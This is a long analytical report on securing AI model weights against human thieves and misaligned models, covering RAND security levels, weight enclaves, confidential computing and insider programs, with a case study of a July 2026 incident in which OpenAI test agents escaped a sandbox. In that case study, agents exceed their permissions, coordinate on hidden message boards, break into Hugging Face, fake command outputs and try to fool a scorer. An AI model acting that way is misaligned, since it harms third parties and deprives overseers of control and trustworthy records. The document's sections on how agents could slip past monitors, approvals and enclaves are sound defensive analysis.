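An upload limit acts at the last step of a theft, when a thief who can already read the weights tries to send them out. Most other defenses act earlier, either by leaving fewer copies to find and fewer people or programs to exploit, or by making the weights unreadable to a thief who reaches them.

RAND (2024) chose eight measures that leading AI companies should take urgently:

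- Write a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights.
- Keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems.
- Authorize fewer people to access the weights.
- Harden the programs through which people and other software use the weights.
- Run an insider threat program.
- Build several layers of defense, so that one can fail without exposing the weights.
- Hire outside experts to attack the company as real attackers would.
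- Use confidential computing, a set of hardware features that protect the weights while a chip is working with them.

RAND had human attackers in mind, from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. Several of its measures should also hinder a model, but how much depends on the model's job. The table is for an agent that writes software or runs experiments inside the company. "Yes" means that a defense makes theft clearly harder, but not necessarily impossible.

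| Defense | Outside attacker | Human insider | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer people and programs able to read the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the limit covers agents |
| Inference servers separate from machines where agents run code | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Approval by two people | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Encryption tied to hardware | Yes | Partly | Partly |
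| Scrambling the weights in memory | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Protection of the software supply chain | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Upload limits and output checks | Yes | Not against a carried drive | Partly |
| Staff vetting | Little | Yes | No |
| Guards, locks and searches | Break-ins only | Yes | Only through human helpers |
| Threat of prosecution | Little | Yes | No |
| Review of the model's actions | Little | Little | Yes |
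| Limits on the model's tasks | No | No | Yes |

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Limiting copies of the weights helps against any thief, human or model, because the company must protect and monitor each copy, and one forgotten copy can undo good security everywhere else. At SL2, RAND allows researchers to keep copies on other servers if those copies have the same protections. From SL3, the company manages all storage of the weights centrally and keeps them on dedicated machines.

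The measure depends on the company controlling when new copies appear. Training routinely creates copies because engineers save the weights at intervals in case something crashes. If agents run the training jobs, they make those copies and may also maintain the list of where the copies are. The company then needs a separate count that its agents can't edit.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could never be secure unless a company cut the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND proposes limiting what people with access can do. Most work with a model doesn't require freely reading all the weights, so a company can make researchers use a small program that runs the model or takes measurements but makes copying difficult.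 More people can then work with the weights without being able to copy them easily.

The number of people authorized to read the weights is a fair measure of the danger from human thieves, but it becomes misleading once agents work under employees' accounts. If 30 authorized employees each run 20 agents with their own permissions, 600 agents can read the weights while the access list still shows 30 names. To guard against both kinds of thief, a company has to count programs as well as people when it limits access, and give each agent only the permissions its task requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that companies using agents run them in sandboxes, give them as little access as possible and monitor them. Most security teams already know how to apply these established practices.

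An agent that writes the access rules could give itself access or leave a gap to use later. A disloyal engineer could do this too, but usually only in one part of the system, whereas copies of one model may maintain all of it. A person therefore has to review and approve any change to the rules that govern agents, reading the change itself as well as an agent's description of it.

### Keeping agents' code away from the weights

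The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains the most detailed public design for separating agents from weights. The whole network on which the company develops and uses its most sensitive models has no connection to the outside world. That network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for training, inference and any other work that has to read the weights directly. Only code that has passed testing and carries the company's digital signature may run in the enclaves, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place on confined machines outside the enclaves.

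This partly solves a problem that Shlegeris raised, that some AI research needs the weights on the same machine that runs an agent's code. The design moves all other work out of the enclave. An agent can still write a program that has to run in an enclave, but the program can't run until it passes testing and the company signs it. The drawback is that researchers can't experiment interactively, at least when they work directly with the weights.

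Separation helps less against people. A hacker who takes over a machine where agents run code still has to get into the enclave, but an employee who works in the enclave is already past the barrier. Against the model, separation depends on how well the company tests the code, and it is much weaker than it looks if the company uses the same model to do the testing.

The draft describes models that may sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as a distinct kind of insider threat. It says defenses against them "substantially overlap" with defenses against foreign states, but it includes none designed specifically for misaligned models. The enclaves support the claim of overlap fairly well, but the staff measures described below support it much less.

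### Approval by two people

Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve important operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the company's highest internal clearance. Software can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

Two copies of a model can't count as two approvers, since they probably have the same aims. Even when the rule requires human approvers, an approval under a person's name doesn't prove that the person gave it. An agent may be running on the approver's computer while the approver is logged in, or a busy approver may have told an agent to handle routine requests. In either case, the agent has the approver's credentials, and one model may be behind both names in the log. Physical security keys reduce this risk because someone has to press a button on the key, which an agent can't do. RAND requires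 one for sensitive operations from SL2 up, either every time or whenever more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check.

The approver also has to understand the request. If an agent wrote both the program and its summary, an honest person may approve something harmful. The US government's catalog of security measures, on which the SL5 draft builds, advises companies to consider rotating approvers so that two people have less opportunity to conspire. Rotation helps less against a model that works with every approver.

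### Encryption tied to hardware

Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are decrypted. The chip holds its own keys and must prove that it is genuine and running approved software before it receives the weights. It then blocks the rest of the computer from reading them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. RAND's scale requires it from SL4 upward.

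The chips that the SL5 draft calls for could be one of the strongest shared defenses, because they would protect the weights even from an agent or a hacker with administrator rights over the server. Today's chips fall short. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of the isolation, and chipmakers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. AI companies have to ask for better features while a chip is still being designed, years before they can buy it.

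A chip can confirm that the company approved a program, but it can't verify that the program does only what it's supposed to do. An agent that writes approved programs could therefore misuse the weights without breaking the encryption. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that individually harmless operations might leak data when combined, and that current systems can't prevent this. They suggest allowing only approved sequences of operations.

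Confidential computing also adds delay, which Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) put at about 10 to 20 percent in *CloakLM*. They report that most inference therefore runs without this protection. Confidential computing restricts who may read a chip's memory but does not encrypt what is stored there, so somebody with physical access to the hardware might still recover the weights. In a large installation, one machine without the feature is enough to break the protection.

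CloakLM is a cheaper, weaker alternative made entirely of software. It is meant for cases where an AI company rents chips in somebody else's datacenter and a nearby attacker reads the raw contents of their memory. The weights are normally stored there in long, orderly blocks, which helps the attacker reconstruct the model. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order, scatters the pieces across the memory, and can reshuffle them later. It also fills the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic, which slows down copying.

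Jain and colleagues tested it on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights:

| What they measured | Normal set-up | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to copy 48 gigabytes out of a chip's memory | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Most of a model that they could rebuild in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | About 64 megabytes at most |
| Time to answer a request | – | No measurable change |
| Time for each reshuffle | – | About 1.5 seconds per chip |

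Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds longer for the largest. The study reports this as about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which is consistent with one byte per weight. At the more usual two bytes, it would be about half that. Either way, a one-terabyte model would take only 10 to 20 minutes longer to load at the same rate, a short delay for a model that then runs for weeks. Frequent reshuffling slows the service, but performance stayed stable at one reshuffle per 1,500 inference steps.

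Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder, not impossible. They tested only known attacks, so a thief who designs one for scrambled memory might do better. CloakLM also assumes that nobody has compromised the computer that serves the model, because that computer holds the record of where each piece lies. An outside attacker or a datacenter technician may lack that record, but an agent that maintains the serving software works on the computer that holds it, so scrambling the memory does little to stop the agent.

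### Software from outside and from the model

A company's software supply chain includes the code, tools and hardware it gets from others. RAND cites a December 2022 attack that placed malicious code among the components of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. RAND's requirements rise from checking a program's reputation at SL1 to a full inventory at SL3. At SL5, a company may accept only software that it developed itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

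Agents have extended the supply chain to include add-on skills. A comment to the US government by the think tank FDD (2026) describes a marketplace where people download them. In February 2026, a security firm found that 824 of the marketplace's roughly 10,700 skills were harmful or unauthorized. These skills secretly gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. An employee at an AI company who installed one could give an outsider an insider's access, even if neither the employee nor the model was disloyal.

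For this reason, supply chain protection also helps with control. CoSAI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that attackers can plant examples in training data that make a model misbehave only under certain conditions. They can also alter the weights during storage or transfer, and a change to a few weights may have little noticeable effect. Signatures and file checks can reveal such changes. The SL5 draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but says that nobody yet knows how to detect such tampering reliably. These measures don't prevent a model from acquiring bad aims in ordinary training on clean data.

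These measures are based on the assumption that the danger comes from outside suppliers and that internal software is safer. When RAND wrote the SL5 requirement in 2024, "developed internally" mostly meant that employees had written the code. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic. An AI company may therefore get more code from its own model than from any outside supplier, and it has to test the model's code at least as carefully as a supplier's.

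### Defenses that mainly stop people

Vetting helps a company decide whom to trust with access. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five levels and asks employees to disclose their background on a form modeled on the one for US security clearances. For the two highest levels, it adds interviews with the employees and people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting may not be enough against a leading state. Companies also lack governments' classified intelligence about threats, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

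Even government vetting has failed badly. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency had authorized access to highly classified information. Hanssen passed secrets to a hostile state, and the FBI describes Montes as a Cuban spy.

Their memo argues that US agencies should extend their insider programs to the AI models they use. More than 1.3 million people have used the US military's AI platform, and some models now run on classified networks. Most of the existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover a model with access to those networks. The definition of insider risk that agencies use also includes people who do harm by mistake. This fits AI agents well, because they can leak a secret without having any hidden aims.

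Pistillo and colleagues call the risks from models and people "functionally indistinguishable". The phrase fairly describes the harm either could do, but it fits the remedies much less well. Asking about debts and foreign contacts reveals nothing about a model. The memo recommends testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding measures that prevent harm even if a model gets past both. It also wants agencies to decide in advance which behavior would make a model lose its access. Most of this is AI control presented as insider security, and an agency that already has an insider program might find it easier to adopt in that form.

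Guards and searches protect against physical theft, which upload limits and output checks can't stop. These physical defenses hinder a model mainly by hindering any person who helps it. One exception is the SL5 draft's requirement for shielded cabinets around the chips, which is there partly because an advanced model might be able to send signals through the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. The draft cites no test of this, and the danger seems remote compared with that of an agent that has too many permissions.

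The threat of prosecution deters only people the courts can reach. That usually includes an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence officer, but not the officer.

### Defenses that mainly stop the model

Reviewing a model's actions, before or after they happen, helps if a hacker takes over one of the company's agents and acts through it, because the reviewer sees the same suspicious action whoever ordered it. Review is also the main protection against sabotage, but it has no effect on a spy who copies the weights without using the model.

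A company can also restrict the tasks it gives a model. The simplest rule would bar a model from working on the systems that guard its weights or monitor its behavior. The company could apply this rule without knowing the model's aims, but it couldn't use the model, its best programmer, on some of its most important software. A different model could do the work, but it might share the first model's flaws if the same company trained both in similar ways.

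The SL5 draft suggests a milder division of labor, mainly to reduce the data that has to leave an enclave. The most capable model stays inside and produces only a plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside carries it out. This also limits what the stronger model can access. Its plan could still contain a deliberate mistake, but a person can read a plan much faster than a large program.

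### Where security and oversight conflict

RAND wants outside experts to test a company's defenses. Starting at SL3, these testers should have access to the design and the code. Starting at SL4, the company should also treat details of how it protects the weights as sensitive and prioritize preventing leaks over its other goals. A company can meet both demands by hiring a few testers it trusts and binding them to secrecy, but this conflicts with any public demand to know the results. RAND recognized that companies can't responsibly disclose everything, but saw a problem with an "exclusively internally driven process" when a company's responsibilities go beyond its own finances.

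Anthropic blacked out the caveats to its security measures in its August 2026 report. This may have kept useful information from attackers, but it also prevented independent critics from seeing the caveats. At SL5, anyone without the highest clearance who enters the protected area needs a constant escort, and staff log everything the visitor does. An evaluator testing a model there would depend on the company for access, equipment and permission to publish.

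Secrecy can also keep a company's own safety staff from seeing what they are supposed to check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about protecting know-how, recommend limiting each person to what they need to know, and they expect the highest levels to require restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. But safety researchers often can't say in advance what they need to know. Keeping secrets from people also doesn't restrict the agents that maintain the defenses, and those agents may read the internal documents every day. In the worst case, a misaligned model has more information about the safeguards than the people who evaluate them.

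A reasonable compromise is to let vetted evaluators see everything and publish their conclusions without the details. They could report that a barrier failed, how serious the failure was and whether the company fixed it, but not how they got past it. This works only if the company can't veto an unfavorable conclusion.

Monitoring can also conflict with customers' privacy. RAND asks companies to monitor requests to their models for attacks, both automatically and by hand, and Rinberg and colleagues' output check requires a record of every prompt and answer. Hospitals, law firms and banks may refuse to let a supplier keep or read such records. Confidential computing could worsen the conflict, because a company could use it to promise customers that even its own staff can't read their conversations, which would prevent staff from reviewing them for attacks.

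Customer privacy is less of an obstacle to detecting self-exfiltration than to detecting distillation and misuse, because an agent that could reach the weights would normally be working for the developer, which can record its own agents' work without asking a customer. Employees have privacy rights too. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires companies to monitor staff closely, but they leave open whether monitoring this close would be legal in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws.

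Using AI to improve security creates the hardest conflict. Models can find flaws faster than people can, and attackers will use models to do it, so a company that didn't would probably be less safe against human thieves. But a model has to read a system to find its flaws and usually has to change the system to fix them. The more useful the model is for defense, the more it learns about the barriers around its own weights. A misaligned model could fix 99 flaws, deliberately leave one open, and still appear to have an excellent record.

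The SL5 draft warns that outside attackers may write code specifically to fool the models that review or harden a company's software. A model fooled this way would approve a dangerous program without having any bad aims of its own.

A company can reduce these risks by having a different model check the work, and by letting a model report flaws in the most sensitive systems but not change them. It can also follow RAND's SL4 requirement to shrink the part of the system on which the weights' security depends until staff can review all of it, often by hand. People could then verify every change a model proposes to that part. Models would still have to check most of the company's other code, because there is too much of it for people to read.

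## What failed when OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had staged the escape, so the incident is the best available test of whether security and control fail together. OpenAI published a technical report about it on August 26. The same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what the agents did and why.

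The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. It relied on a sandbox with no direct internet access to contain the agents, but they could still fetch software through a shared internal package service. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

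### From the first alerts to the shutdown

OpenAI's report dates the main events as follows:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training left messages for one another in the package service, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw instances of both |
| June 27 | Agents taking ExploitGym moved around the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
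| July 5 | The package service was down after days of heavy use by agents | Responders found that agents had administrator rights over it, took it offline and replaced it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | – |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert on record |
| July 11–13 | Agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which shut them out |
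| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research cloud | A security tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts, according to The Record. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but those models' safety filters blocked the work, so the staff switched to an open model they ran themselves.

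Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI was also slow to respond when it did get an alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underneath their test environment and created a new administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to interfere with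 the tool. But the security failure also put part of the company's oversight at risk, because a model that wanted to stay hidden would have had good reason to interfere.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but a message board appeared on July 8, and Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on it. In about five days, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

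This bears on the comparison between models and disloyal employees. A company may not be able to keep copies of a model from conspiring just by giving them no shared channel. These agents found a channel on their own and organized quickly. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments to help the group learn, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own test results.

The investigation had tight limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they saw dated from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's systems and how good its safeguards were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, but they wrote that, except where they said so, it had removed nothing important to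 their conclusions.

The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their explanations of individual agents' motives, which depend more on the model's judgment.

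Later evidence suggested that the incident went beyond the message board. In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. According to Blumenthal, the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had taken steps to cut off access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope, and reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry.

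### Isolation without monitoring

The sandbox, the limits on outgoing connections and the access rules of the package service failed in turn, followed on July 19 by the separation between the test environment and the cloud systems beneath it. Some of these barriers shared a weak point, the package service. It sat inside the network barrier and could reach the outside world, so an agent that gained control of it could get around the barrier. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls.

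Few other safeguards backed up these barriers. OpenAI already used other models to check its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, for signs of trouble. But it had focused this monitoring on agents that write code for its staff and had largely left out research work such as training and testing. The test also lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customer products had, including instructions to stay within bounds and an optional reviewer model that checks risky actions before they run.

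After the incident, OpenAI tested some of these safeguards. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewer model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested it on. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI produced them itself, already knowing what to look for. Still, they suggest that much of the control failure came from leaving existing tools switched off.

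OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, since a test of hacking ability is useless if a filter blocks the hacking. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a program that only reads what the agents write and alerts staff would not have lowered their scores. The case for watching a test closely gets stronger as a company tests more dangerous abilities and removes more safeguards to do so.

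Security and control did fail together in July, but mostly because OpenAI had relied on the sandbox for both and monitored less because of it. Once agents got out, the company had to depend on Hugging Face and on a general security tool that looked for odd network and account activity.

### Early alerts that fit no category

OpenAI concedes in its report that it had enough information to act earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the package service as a message board. On June 27, on-call responders traced an alert to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. The alert may have seemed harmless because a test in which agents are supposed to hack will set off hacking alarms, but OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons.

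The response on July 5 was much stronger, and competent by the standards of ordinary security. Responders treated the compromise as a security incident, closed the flaw the agents had used, revoked the credentials the agents shared and told the software's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Two days later the tests resumed with much the same models and tasks, and agents were back on the internet within hours.

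Fixing the flaw dealt with the security problem but did not change the agents' behavior. A human intruder who loses one way in may give up or move to an easier target, but these agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them. Part of the research model's training had also taken place while the earlier message board and internet access were available.

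OpenAI explained that such behavior doesn't always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories" and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams. Shlegeris raised a similar objection in 2024 to leaving rogue deployments to security staff. In this case, the security staff saw a compromised service, another team had seen agents passing notes, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected the two. Blumenthal's letter quotes a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company.

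### Agents that were trying to pass a test

This began with agents trying to score on a test, not trying to escape. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators think some of these are impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks and large budgets kept looking for other ways to score, and many ended up at the package service, where they found each other.

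In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found, however, that within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked and fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

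The agents feared a scorer that did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI checked only the answers, so the agents could have got full marks without leaving the sandbox.

The agents' aims were narrow, but many recognized that they were exceeding their limits. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it judged that this would be manipulation. No agent alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and some of these said they had no way to do so, but did not look for one.

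The agents' motive matters less for weight security than for control. The access they gained on July 19 would have been just as useful to a model that wanted to copy itself, and a model might one day want a copy of some weights simply to do better at a task. For control, motive matters because a scheming model would have left OpenAI less evidence. Agents that are cheating on a test leave plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and make little effort to hide from people. In the records they examined, Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human attention.

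This incident also doesn't establish how OpenAI's models behave elsewhere. Reuters reported notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints, which sound much more like preparation for an escape. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes Reuters as saying it could not establish a link between those notes and the July attack. The same report mentioned earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

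### Whether any weights left

*But have the weights left the server* called for proof that no copy of the model had got out, even if a copy was unlikely. Other safety-critical industries have to show that disasters are extremely improbable, and the post called for the same requirement after every sandbox escape. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had appealed more broadly for "radical transparency", which ITPro reports included releasing the details of the attack for others to study.

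Commenters who doubted that any weights had left mainly cited the separation between the test environment and the machines that hold the weights. One also argued that an agent moving through OpenAI's own network would set off far more alarms than one attacking an outside company.

The incident partly supports the point about alarms. Activity inside OpenAI's cloud triggered the July 19 alert, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had set off no alarm at OpenAI. But agents had regained administrator rights over the package service on July 13, and OpenAI records no alert until six days later.

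In its report, OpenAI does not say whether any model weights left its systems, whether any agent tried to reach them, or whether the systems the agents controlled had any route to them. It mentions weights only when describing the clean-up. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the family of research models and locked down its weights, although it found one more version to shut down on July 29. It then moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies it found in their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

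These are all sensible precautions after a break-in, and they aren't evidence that an agent got near the weights. They do show that copies of the weights had been kept in research locations that OpenAI later considered unsuitable. Readers of the report can't tell how well protected those locations were, or whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to them.

The size of the weights would have made them harder to steal, but an agent would still have had enough time. A terabyte of weights is almost 1,400 times as large as the largest file whose size the report gives, a 731-megabyte private dataset that agents copied. An agent that had reached the weights when the alarm sounded on July 19 could have sent out the full terabyte before the shutdown began. It would have needed to transfer about 50 megabytes a second, a modest speed for a datacenter. OpenAI has not said what limits it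 had in place, so it is unclear whether anything would have blocked or noticed the transfer.

The agents' sudden disappearance is another hint that they still depended on OpenAI's servers. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators, and the attack on Hugging Face weakened considerably. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was luck. The disappearance is not evidence of whether the other agents, which had far more access inside the company on July 19, also depended on those servers.

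Outsiders have not settled the matter either. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues stopped at July 13 and did not examine the extent of the compromise. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but it is unclear from the report whether these included the location of the weights. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar (2026) and other members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether it knew the model could move to other servers, but they did not ask whether any weights had left. In a follow-up on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI still had not explained what became of the data and credentials the agents took.

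Proof would also require records that the agents could not have altered. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in at least 96 of the records they examined, where an agent had made a command appear to return something it had not. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests aimed at the imaginary scorer, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results unless OpenAI is referring to different records from the ones Wijk and colleagues examined.

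It is still unlikely that any weights left. No evidence points to a theft, the agents had a different goal, and leading companies guard the machines that run their models more closely than their test environments. But OpenAI could justify that conclusion much better by saying where the weights were, whether any access the agents gained would have worked there, and how much data left in July from the machines that held them. The best evidence of that amount would be a count from independent devices like those Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, proposed in 2024 for enforcing upload limits. Vetted outsiders could confirm the answers without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

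### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on August 18. Its longer-term plan has four parts:

- Security: OpenAI is cutting research systems off from all but a short list of approved outside destinations. Its riskiest work may not reach the open internet, even indirectly. Agents' code has to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, and OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the defenses to find weaknesses.
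- Monitoring: OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing of its leading models, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. Serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.
- Alignment: Training will more consistently discourage cheating, unauthorized access and misuse of channels between agents. OpenAI will also test models that it never plans to release, and set thresholds at which bad behavior during training triggers a response.
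- Incident response: OpenAI is defining which kinds of behavior staff must report upward, which teams have to be involved, and who may decide to pause or end a test.

The security measures would hinder a human thief almost as much as a model, particularly the limits on outgoing connections, which include checks on data volume. The incident response rules most directly address what went wrong on June 27. The new 30-minute rule would have required staff to explain why the activity was harmless or stop the test.

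OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. That breach began early on July 11, three days after agents first reached the internet through the replacement package service, so the alert could still have come after the agents got out. OpenAI also made this claim in hindsight, and checking it was outside the investigators' scope.

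Even a day's warning would probably have been enough to protect Hugging Face if somebody had acted on it. On June 27 OpenAI had two weeks' warning and let the test run. The new monitoring also works only if models write down their reasoning honestly and in a form that others can read. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI itself described GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, as "less monitorable" than its predecessors, and the model showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being watched.

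## What each kind of work is worth when the other fails

Security and control failed together at OpenAI in July 2026. If only one fails, the value of the other depends on how the harm would happen. Good control can stop a model from escaping through weak security, but it can't restrain a copy that a spy has already taken. Simple arithmetic shows how much of the disagreement over priorities comes from this difference between escape and theft.

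### Two formulas

Let s be the chance that weight security holds and c the chance that control holds. Assume for now that the two are independent, so a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely.

A misaligned model that tries to copy itself to an outside machine has to get past both. Monitoring might catch it preparing the transfer, and if not, an upload limit might still block it. The model escapes only if both fail:

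chance of escape = (1 − s) × (1 − c)

In other cases, safety needs both to hold. Suppose a developer keeps a misaligned model under control, but a thief would run a stolen copy without any control measures, and that copy would cause the disaster the developer had prevented. Then:

chance of safety = s × c

Now suppose the developer improves its control measures and raises c from 0.8 to 0.9. The gain depends on how good its security is:

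| Chance that security holds | Chance of escape | Gain | Chance of safety when theft undoes control | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls from 0.20 to 0.10 | 0.10 | Stays at 0 | None |
| 0.5 | Falls from 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.05 | Rises from 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | Falls from 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.01 | Rises from 0.72 to 0.81 | 0.09 |

With no security, only control keeps the model from escaping, so better control is worth the most against escape. It is worth nothing against theft, because a thief always succeeds. With very good security, better control is worth more against theft than against escape.

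Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, makes an argument similar to the second formula. His *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) sets two minimum requirements for an AI company. Its weights must be secured at SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully. He argues that if the weights aren't secure, most other alignment work would have far less effect, because nobody could guarantee that whoever runs the model is using that work.

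"Far less" is still more than zero, which is the value the formula gives control when s = 0. The formula assumes that every failure of security leads to disaster, but a thief might have too few chips or might use control measures too. Let t be the chance that a failure of security leads to disaster through a stolen copy. The chance of safety is then c × (1 − t × (1 − s)). With no security and t = 0.3, raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the chance of safety from 0.56 to 0.63, which is 70 percent of the gain it would bring with perfect security.

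The value of s also depends on the attacker. A company with a tight upload limit and weak protection against spies might have an s of 0.9 against its own model and close to 0 against a leading state. Better control would gain about 0.01 against escape and almost nothing against theft. If those were the only dangers, the company should spend its next dollar on keeping the state out.

### Harm that only one kind of work can prevent

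A model that sabotages its work doesn't have to get past weight security, so the chance of harm is 1 − c. Redwood Research's post on rogue deployments describes a hypothetical model that slips carefully chosen errors into its analyses for the CIA until the agency recommends a foolish war. If a spy steals a well-behaved model and uses it to build weapons, control doesn't help, and the chance of harm is 1 − s.

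The table compares the four routes for a company that starts with s = 0.5 and c = 0.8:

| Route to harm | Chance of harm if someone tries | Gain from raising c to 0.9 | Gain from raising s to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model escapes | (1 − s) × (1 − c) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| A stolen copy undoes control | 1 − s × c | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| The model sabotages its work | 1 − c | 0.10 | None |
| A spy misuses a stolen copy | 1 − s | None | 0.10 |

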